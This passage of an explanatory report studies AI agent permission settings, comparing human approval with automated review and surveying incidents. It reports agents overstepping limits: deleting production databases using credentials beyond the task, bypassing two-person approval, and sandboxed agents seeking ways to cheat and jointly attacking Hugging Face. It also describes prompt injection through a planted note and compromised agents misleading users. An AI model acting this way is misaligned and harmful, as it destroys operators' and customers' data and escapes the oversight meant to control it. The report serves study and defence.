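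Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helped clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. Another could read live systems and write bug reports but couldn't change anything. A third had only the access rights of the person using it. Agents that dealt with outsiders tended to have the tightest workflows, with mandatory human approval at critical steps. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox with automatic checks on the results.

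These settings are far more cautious than the ones many programmers choose. One reason may be that a programmer can test code, while an AI agent's mistake in insurance may go unnoticed until the insurer loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed. But the interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, and got much of their security as a by-product of keeping the agent simple, so their caution wasn't always meant to protect outsiders. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% of the surveyed practitioners named technical performance, including reliability, and only 3% named governance.

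The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, events and an online course, and they present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not of how common each practice is. The data are also about a year old. Teams limited the number of steps partly because 2025 models were unreliable, and may have loosened those limits as models improved.

Anthropic's February study is broader but less detailed. Besides Claude Code, it examined about one million actions by agents that other firms had built on Anthropic's models. Software development accounted for nearly half of these actions, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.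 Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures are rough. Claude classified each action from the surrounding text, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Claude also couldn't always tell real actions from tests. For example, one group of agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency with a high degree of independence, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the trades took place. The figures may also miss some human review, because a firm may have checked an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

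Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where agents have the most opportunity to cause unexpected damage. One possible reason is that long tasks have more steps to approve. Experienced users may also take on more of these tasks.

Agents increasingly use tools that make changes as well as tools that read information. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classified 177,000 tools that developers had published through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of use over 16 months. These tools can, for example, edit files, send emails or make financial transactions. Programming again accounted for most of the tools (67%) and downloads (90%). A list of tools shows what agents could do if operators connected those tools, but not what spending limits or approvals the operators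 added.

People who aren't programmers are also taking up programming agents quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through an organisation grew 189-fold between August 2025 and June 2026, but doesn't give the starting number. The accompanying research paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), finds that 17.3% of OpenAI's organisational users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. Much of this growth is therefore happening inside firms that could set a common policy. OpenAI's report covers how long these people's tasks are and which departments they work in, but not which approval policies they use or whether their employers chose those policies.

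## Does approving each action by hand make an agent safer?

Manual approval, which seems the cautious choice in all of these products, protects anyone only when people refuse bad requests. If they approve nearly everything, the firm gets delays and little added safety. In several experiments published in 2026, people refused anywhere from about 5% to about 75% of bad requests.

### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

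When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that automated review would become Claude Code's default, it published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor hired them for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment, so they weren't working on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which didn't run even if the tester approved it.

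The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that they refused. The other two figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

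Adding a tester as a second check behind auto mode would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers refused only 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, well below their overall rate.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar prompts. Part of the drop may have another cause, because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report how the experimenters chose when to make the swap. Fatigue also can't explain why people let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

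The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since a mistake couldn't damage anything they cared about. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was defending a change of default that lets its agents run for longer without interruption. The experiment measured only missed dangerous commands, not needless blocks, which ran at 0.4% in Anthropic's March test. Even so, users with a stake in the work would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as these testers to match auto mode.

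The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison agreed on his personal blog that people stop paying attention to constant prompts and that auto mode is the better solution. He also pointed to the 11% of commands that auto mode missed and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

For those results, the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the protection came from the models' own resistance. The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether a person would have done worse.

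### Approval rates and real sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. They approve only 61% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic sees this difference as a sign that many people approve single prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, though. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and the rest are useful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design. The figures do show that users engage with plans, where they can see what the agent is trying to achieve.

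Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, again from 0 to 10. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every level of severity.

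This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each setting has 10,000 sessions, of which 24 are seriously harmful. If the safety systems flag 381 of the manual sessions, the share of flagged sessions that are seriously harmful is 6.3%. If they flag 1,000 of the auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also flag blocked attempts, the share is 2.4%. Auto mode would have a much lower share even though both settings had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged under each setting.

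Users also chose their own settings, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Many had allow rules, so a person may not have reviewed every harmful action in a manual session. The 6.3% may therefore reflect broad rules as well as inattentive reviewers. The comparison is still relevant to an operator choosing between the two modes as people actually use them.

### Rules that put off the decision

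Users can decide in advance instead of answering constant prompts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who had no software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

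| Design | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model filters, person decides the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than people with the filter. The 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for the greater chance of a false positive when testing several differences at once, but the 14.5-point difference did not.

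The rules failed because most of them only postponed the decision. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. People had approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules. Every use of private information in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without stopping any necessary work, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

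Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and users are entitled to accept help they hadn't requested. But users also approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where they were prompted to approve such an action.

Yan can't show why people with rules approved more. They saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so their approvals are hard to compare with the other groups'. Yan also added extra people to the rules group after random assignment ended, though the result was similar without them.

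The experiment gives manual approval some support, since the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach. But the session had only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. The filter group also doesn't show how well automated review works, because the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the person and never blocked anything itself.

### Why people catch so few dangerous actions

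People judge an action better when the approval prompt shows them what it will cause. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

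Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, people refused 45% of the unsafe requests. They refused 57% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 68% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The rate reached 76% when the prompt also linked those steps and stated their combined effect, though the last increase could be due to chance. This fullest version took a median of 33 seconds per decision, twice as long as the ordinary prompt, so 50 decisions would take nearly half an hour.

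Ordinary approval prompts for programming agents help much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py` that didn't show what the script would do.

A clearer display doesn't always make people much more accurate at checking an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people checked an agent's answers with a redesigned display of its assumptions and steps. They found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and they felt more confident when they missed an error. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. With so few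 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

Rare dangers are also easier to miss than common ones. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

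This probably explains part of the gap between the experiments. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, so the volunteers soon learned to expect them. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary work. Motivation reduces the effect, so people protecting their own files may do better than Anthropic's testers. But research from outside the vendors has also found a low catch rate. In *Are You Sure?*, an experiment with 303 people by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), only 8.6% noticed that a compromised agent was misleading them.

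### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem grows with time, as "oversight degrades the overseer". A good reviewer has to follow the agent's plan, foresee side effects and judge each step as an expert would, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. The reviewer also gets less practice at the work as the agent takes over more of it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine becomes able to do more.

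Mitchell and colleagues add that poor reviewing could affect future models. Vendors often train and evaluate models using signals of user approval. A tired person approves a plan that is confidently worded and easy to skim, and if a vendor counts that approval as success, the next model may produce more plans like it. They present this feedback loop as a risk and haven't measured it.

Their position paper takes much of its evidence from older automation, chatbots and essay writing. The drop within Anthropic's sessions fits the claim that reviewing tires people, but a loss of skill would take months to show. Anthropic's usage records from Claude Code are more encouraging, since experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did. So there is fairly good evidence of short-term fatigue, but little evidence that supervising agents does lasting damage.

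Their remedies go beyond better prompts. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's proposal, or review a whole unit of work at once instead of each step separately. Firms could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could choose reviewers who don't benefit from a fast approval and free them from targets that reward speed. Firms could also plant known errors, as Anthropic's experimenters did, and give anyone who misses one a rest or more training.

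Planted errors might improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it, because they make bad requests more common. But in other kinds of search, researchers have found it hard to reduce people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. Mitchell and colleagues concede that tracking reviewers in this way is workplace surveillance, and that early evidence suggests users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

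Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people might learn to supervise agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. They dispute that better explanations will be enough, because tired people don't read explanations closely and may trust the agent more for offering them. Results from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support this second argument, but results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that the right information can still help a good deal.

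A cheaper remedy is to ask less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires, so that sending more actions to the person first improves safety and then reduces it. Turan simulated this curve and has no data from real reviewers, but Anthropic's figures can illustrate the trade-off. If an agent asks about everything and the dangerous request comes after 50 others, the person refuses it about 5% of the time. Suppose the agent instead asks only about its ten riskiest actions, and the dangerous one is among them 70% of the time. A fresh reviewer refuses 17% of those, so the setting stops about 12% of the dangerous actions:

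0.70 × 0.17 ≈ 0.12

The setting with fewer prompts does better if it picks out at least 29% of the dangerous actions (0.05 ÷ 0.17). Both results are poor, but asking less often helps much more if the firm uses the saved time to make each remaining prompt informative.

### What a model misses as a reviewer

Automated review also looks weaker in independent tests, especially when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous tasks to test Claude Code's auto mode. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later ran 128 of those tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's automated reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's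 approved 80%. The reviewers didn't block these actions significantly more often than legitimate ones.

In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then stated the permitted environment, owner and component in a sentence added to each request, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

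| Product | Unauthorised actions approved, before → after | Legitimate actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Claude Code's first figure is 67% here rather than 54% because the reviewer judged the same 24 actions again and gave different answers. With so few actions, the figures are rough. The added sentences also came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. When the agents themselves received these sentences and ran the tasks again from the start, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

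Stronger reviewing models didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 cut Claude Code's misses to one in 24, but only because it refused to give any verdict when asked to reason about an action, and the software treats a missing verdict as a block. Codex's reviewer approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions for which it rated the user's authorisation as low, usually noting that the damage would be small or reversible.

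The case for human review is strongest here, because users know whose files they meant. But nobody has tested whether people who wrote vague requests would catch these actions midway through a long session. An operator can get much of the benefit by stating whose files are meant in the instructions, where the automated reviewer can use that information every time.

The reviewing model may also make the same mistakes as the agent. In these tests, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and reviewer, and Claude Code used two models from one vendor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

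Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' separate error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. This rises to 4.2% with a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family, and to 3.3% with the 0.26 they measured for different families. A reviewer from another vendor therefore helps less than one might hope, and making either model more accurate may help more. Gorbett and colleagues tested open models on fixed factual claims, so the exact numbers may not apply to agents.

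*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that a flaw in a widely used model also affects every firm at once. Suppose 1,000 shops' agents read the same malicious web page and propose the same dangerous command. If the model reviewing the command recognises the danger, every shop is safe, but if it misses it, all 1,000 are harmed. If the owners review the command instead and each refuses 14% of the time, about 860 shops are harmed. The total damage is similar to when the model misses the command, but about 140 owners have noticed something odd and could warn the others.

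The remaining objection is that if a model approves each action, no person has agreed to it, and people may blame the model instead of those who built it and chose its settings. But a human approver can be wrongly blamed too, and a hurried approval does little to protect customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who approves 300 proposals a day, and borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a failure without having had the information or authority to prevent it. It argues that the firm remains responsible, though no court has yet divided responsibility between a firm and the reviewer of its agent.

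### Which settings are really permissive?

The share of dangerous actions a setting stops is a better measure of how cautious it is than the number of approval prompts it produces.

| Setting | Conditions of the test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | No reviewer | Almost none |
| Manual approval | After 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Manual approval | Early in a session | About 17% |
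| Automated review | Vague requests | 7–46%, depending on the product |
| Automated review | Permitted scope stated in full | 74–92%, depending on the product |
| Manual approval with consequences shown | Half of the requests unsafe | 76% |
| Automated review | Clearly dangerous commands | 89% |

The rows come from different experiments with different kinds of danger, so small gaps between them mean little. The large gaps suggest that when a busy person approves every command by hand, the result is closer to bypass mode than to strict control. Automated review is stricter in most cases, but it is also permissive when the request is vague and the agent's login can reach other people's data.

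Manual approval is the cautious choice when prompts are rare, show the consequences and go to someone with time to read them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line summaries of code changes were less likely to approve access to secrets or destructive commands, which suggests that giving people something concrete to check helps.

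For the lamp shop, this means removing most of the approval prompts. The payment system can cap refunds, and an automated reviewer with written limits can handle routine changes to the website. The owner could then receive two or three requests a week, for actions that nobody can undo. One might read, "This email will go to 600 customers and show every recipient the others' addresses."

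## Who has borne the harm when agents with broad permissions went wrong?

In public incidents, the firm running the agent has usually been harmed first. When agents go wrong without an attacker, they most often delete data, which mostly belongs to that firm. This counts against the idea that the rare harms of permissive settings fall mainly on others. But harm to the firm can quickly spread to its customers, and some incidents have hurt people who had no dealings with the agent.

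### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the company's programming agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging copy of its system. The founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then destroyed the company's production data.

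The agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a credential that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed storage to be deleted. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy, but the volume held the live database and its backups, and a single request deleted them all in nine seconds.

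Written instructions didn't prevent the deletion. According to Crane, both Cursor's system prompt and the project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Its website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older interface that deleted data immediately, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

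Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed. Both Crane and Railway had a reason to blame somebody else. Even on Railway's account, a token limited to the live environment could still have deleted the live database, because the restrictions controlled where a token worked and not which actions it allowed.

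It is less clear who, if anyone, had switched off human approval. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critical commentary, points out that Cursor asks for approval before using outside tools unless the user has put them on an allow list, and blames the PocketOS team for turning this protection off. But the command Crane published went straight to Railway's interface, not through one of those tools, so this explanation may not fit. Crane doesn't say which approval mode the agent was in.

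The next morning, travellers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so every later booking and new account was missing. Crane spent Saturday helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying for accounts that no longer existed in the database. Farrant (2026), in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology*, put the outage at more than 30 hours.

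The data came back on Sunday. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and its chief executive restored the database within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface.

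PocketOS lost a weekend and some of its reputation, and the rental firms and their customers lost much of a Saturday. The rental firms hadn't chosen the agent or its settings, and Crane wrote that they had no idea such a thing was possible. He had contacted lawyers, but none of these accounts mentions any payment to PocketOS, the rental firms or their customers. A few days later, he told ABC that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would keep using it every day.

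### Losses that stayed with the operator

The reported deletion of a Swedish television series looked like a clear case of an operator harming only itself. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the claim in English, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cited *Aftonbladet*'s figure of hundreds of lost days of work.

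The Swedish broadcaster TV4 investigated the deletion of a reality series and blamed human error and a failed backup. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's programme director said no AI was involved and the raw footage had survived. The series still had to be edited again, and its premiere moved from November to 2027. TV4's account conflicts with that of unnamed sources, but on present evidence this wasn't an agent failure.

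A better-documented case dates from July 2025, when Replit's programming agent deleted the live database of a company called SaaStr. SaaStr's founder, who was using the agent, had declared a freeze on changes and told it many times to change nothing without permission. But the agent had credentials for the live database and could run commands without approval for each one.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the incident offline in two versions to test whether the agent's access caused it. In one, the software's tests shared a database with the live site, so an agent that ran the tests to check its work would wipe 1,206 records. In the other, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one.

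The researchers rebuilt 96 incidents in all. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. When the researchers removed only the feature blamed for the harm, the rate was at most 1%. They can't establish what happened inside each company because they don't have its logs, but the results suggest that an ordinary hazard, such as a test that touches live data, is often sufficient to cause the damage.

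Other operators have lost money directly. The same collection includes a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the security company Cyera, lists three separate bills of $47,000 from agents stuck in loops and a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days. Like the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, these losses fell on the people who had deployed the agents. Neither study records whether a vendor covered any of the losses.

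Some reports of this kind have little supporting evidence. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 project files in 103 seconds, but the claim came from a Reddit post that is no longer online.

### Losses that reached other people

Amazon's programming agent Kiro caused an outage in 2025 that affected people who had never used the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, and bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

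Halamish and Tokarev add that the agent had decided to delete and recreate part of the live system, and that the outage affected a tool customers use to analyse their cloud costs. Losing that tool for half a day would have been a nuisance for most customers. Neither study reports any compensation. An agent with the same access to a more important system could have done far more damage, and the customers would have had just as little say in its settings.

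The clearest case of harm to an outside party came from a test. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises in sandboxes it meant to isolate. The agents could reach a shared internal store of software packages, and some that had been given impossible tasks searched it for a way to cheat. One agent opened a message board that about 1,200 agents used, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials.

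In a small offline version of the first step, Wang, Alam and colleagues gave half of the agents a task they couldn't finish. Of the 35 stuck agents, 11 asked for help on a shared message board when the configuration listed one, but no agent posted when the same line listed a read-only copy instead. An instruction not to message other agents was much less effective. In a variant of the test with that rule, 39 of 50 stuck agents still posted.

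Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision about what those sandboxes could reach. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and had misled people about safety. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, which cites the Hugging Face incident among others. The case was only weeks old in early December, and because the state brought it, a settlement or judgment might still leave Hugging Face to bear its own clean-up costs.

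Attackers can also use an agent's mistake to reach people who have no direct connection to the agent. A software package is reusable code that other people's programs download and run, so anyone who can publish a new version can affect everyone who installs it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2026 incident in which, after an agent acted, a credential for releasing a package was exposed and somebody used it to publish an unauthorised version.

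Such a release directly harms the users who install it, and the maintainers have to withdraw it and repair their reputation. The registry's summary doesn't give the number of users affected or mention compensation. In a separate research demonstration, code controlled by the attacker ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented.

Customers who know which firm harmed them have a better chance of redress than a package user whose computer starts misbehaving months later and who first has to find out why. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements to a passenger. Blycha and colleagues also argue that, after so many published incidents, firms can't easily claim that an agent's overreach was unforeseeable. They are promoting their own legal system for registering agents, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

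### Cyera's 188 cases

Individual cases can't show who usually bears the harm. To count incidents more widely, Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions of failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified incidents relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

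They don't report what share harmed outsiders. Their categories allow a rough guess, but the last column here is inferred from the type of damage and is not in their data.

| Type of incident | Number | Who would usually lose first |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | The operator |
| Money lost or wasted | 19 | The operator |
| Fabricated or silently corrupted records | 23 | The operator, then anyone relying on the records |
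| Services or physical systems disrupted | 30 | Customers or the public |
| Data or secrets exposed | 22 | The people described in the data, or the operator if the secrets were its own |
| Weak access controls or bypassed safeguards | 59 | Often nobody yet |

Leaving out the last row, the operator would lose first in 107 of 159 incidents, about two-thirds. But PocketOS is in the top row, and its customers suffered too. The six rows add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference.

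Cyera sells data-security products, so it benefits if readers think the problem is large and growing. Some of its cases are also doubtful. The service category includes robotaxis, which aren't AI agents in the sense used here. One exposure case concerns 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot, but the description suggests that people left a database open, not that an agent leaked the records. Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, which conflicts with accounts from Railway and ABC News.

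### What the other collections count

Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 reports against the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76, often because a number, date or model name was wrong, and found that two, including the television story, conflicted with their sources. Of the incidents that met their criteria, 72 had caused harm outside a test or demonstration, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The main harm was data loss in 32 of the 72, disclosure of data in ten, and escape from containment in another ten.

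This fits the view that operators are usually harmed first, since agents mostly delete data belonging to whoever gave them access. But the researchers, who chose their categories to study why agents fail, labelled each incident by setting, cause, attacker and type of harm, not by victim. The label "data loss", for example, covers both a developer's lost files and a hospital's lost appointments.

Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent security, list 487 records, of which 92 are safety failures without an attacker. Real people or organisations suffered harm in 87 of those. Each event gets one record however many people it affects, so a developer who loses a folder counts as much as PocketOS and all its rental firms together. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) likewise treats the PocketOS deletion as a single incident, though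 it names both the company and its customers as victims.

After Kumar and colleagues adjusted for how incidents became public, using the whole registry, 41% of incidents with approval-gated agents caused real harm, compared with 45% of those with fully autonomous agents. The unadjusted figures make permissive settings look much worse, at 8% and 54% among incidents in which a generative AI system acted, but most of the approval-gated records come from researchers who reported a weakness before it hurt anyone.

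The registry also cannot link harm to particular permissions. Kumar and colleagues found too little information about agents' authority or the size of financial losses to analyse either, and tool access is listed as unknown in all 487 records. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had the same problem with their 695 incidents, because reports rarely describe approval requirements consistently. This gap matters because an operator's settings may have caused an incident even if nobody recorded them.

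### Whose losses become public?

Operators are well placed to notice their own losses. Crane knew within minutes that the database was gone, understood which agent had done it, and wrote a post that drew more than 6.8 million views. A traveller who waited at a rental desk on Saturday may only have heard that the computers were down. If an agent leaks an address and a fraudster uses it a year later, the victim is unlikely to trace the fraud to the agent.

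Firms have reasons not to disclose harm to others, especially when doing so could lead to a lawsuit. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

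Those incidents involve every kind of AI, from search engines to chatbots, so the percentages don't apply directly to agents. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the people harmed by AI are often not its users. By comparison, the harm from agents appears unusually concentrated on their operators. This may be because so many agents are programming tools working on their owners' files, or because the harm agents do to outsiders is harder to see.

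Published incidents could also overstate the share that harms outsiders. Businesses hide embarrassing losses of their own, and Halamish and Tokarev think that most leaked secrets and quietly reversed mistakes never become public. Journalists have more reason to cover an outage that affects thousands of customers than a freelancer's missing folder. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than the published one, though untraceable harm makes a higher share somewhat more likely.

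A count of incidents can also be accurate and still give the wrong impression of who bears the cost. Suppose that 99 in every 100 harmful incidents cost the operator $10,000 each, and the other one costs outsiders $10 million. Outsiders then bear about 91% of the total loss. If each incident independently has a 1% chance of being the expensive kind, the chance that a collection of 72 contains none is

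0.99⁷² ≈ 0.48

In nearly half of such collections, the operators would appear to have borne all the harm. Even if 72 incidents were a random sample and none was catastrophic for outsiders, the sample would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate of such catastrophes above about 4% of incidents. Agents have had wide access to live business systems for perhaps two years, which is too short to learn much about rare, very large harms.

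## When do speed and cost make a permissive setting pay for the firm at others' expense?

Whether a firm gains from a permissive setting depends on how much a check costs, how often it works, and how much of the harm the firm itself would pay for.

### Pressure to skip the check

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. In response to a separate question, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or only partly read the reasoning that agents display as they work, because of time, fatigue or too much information.

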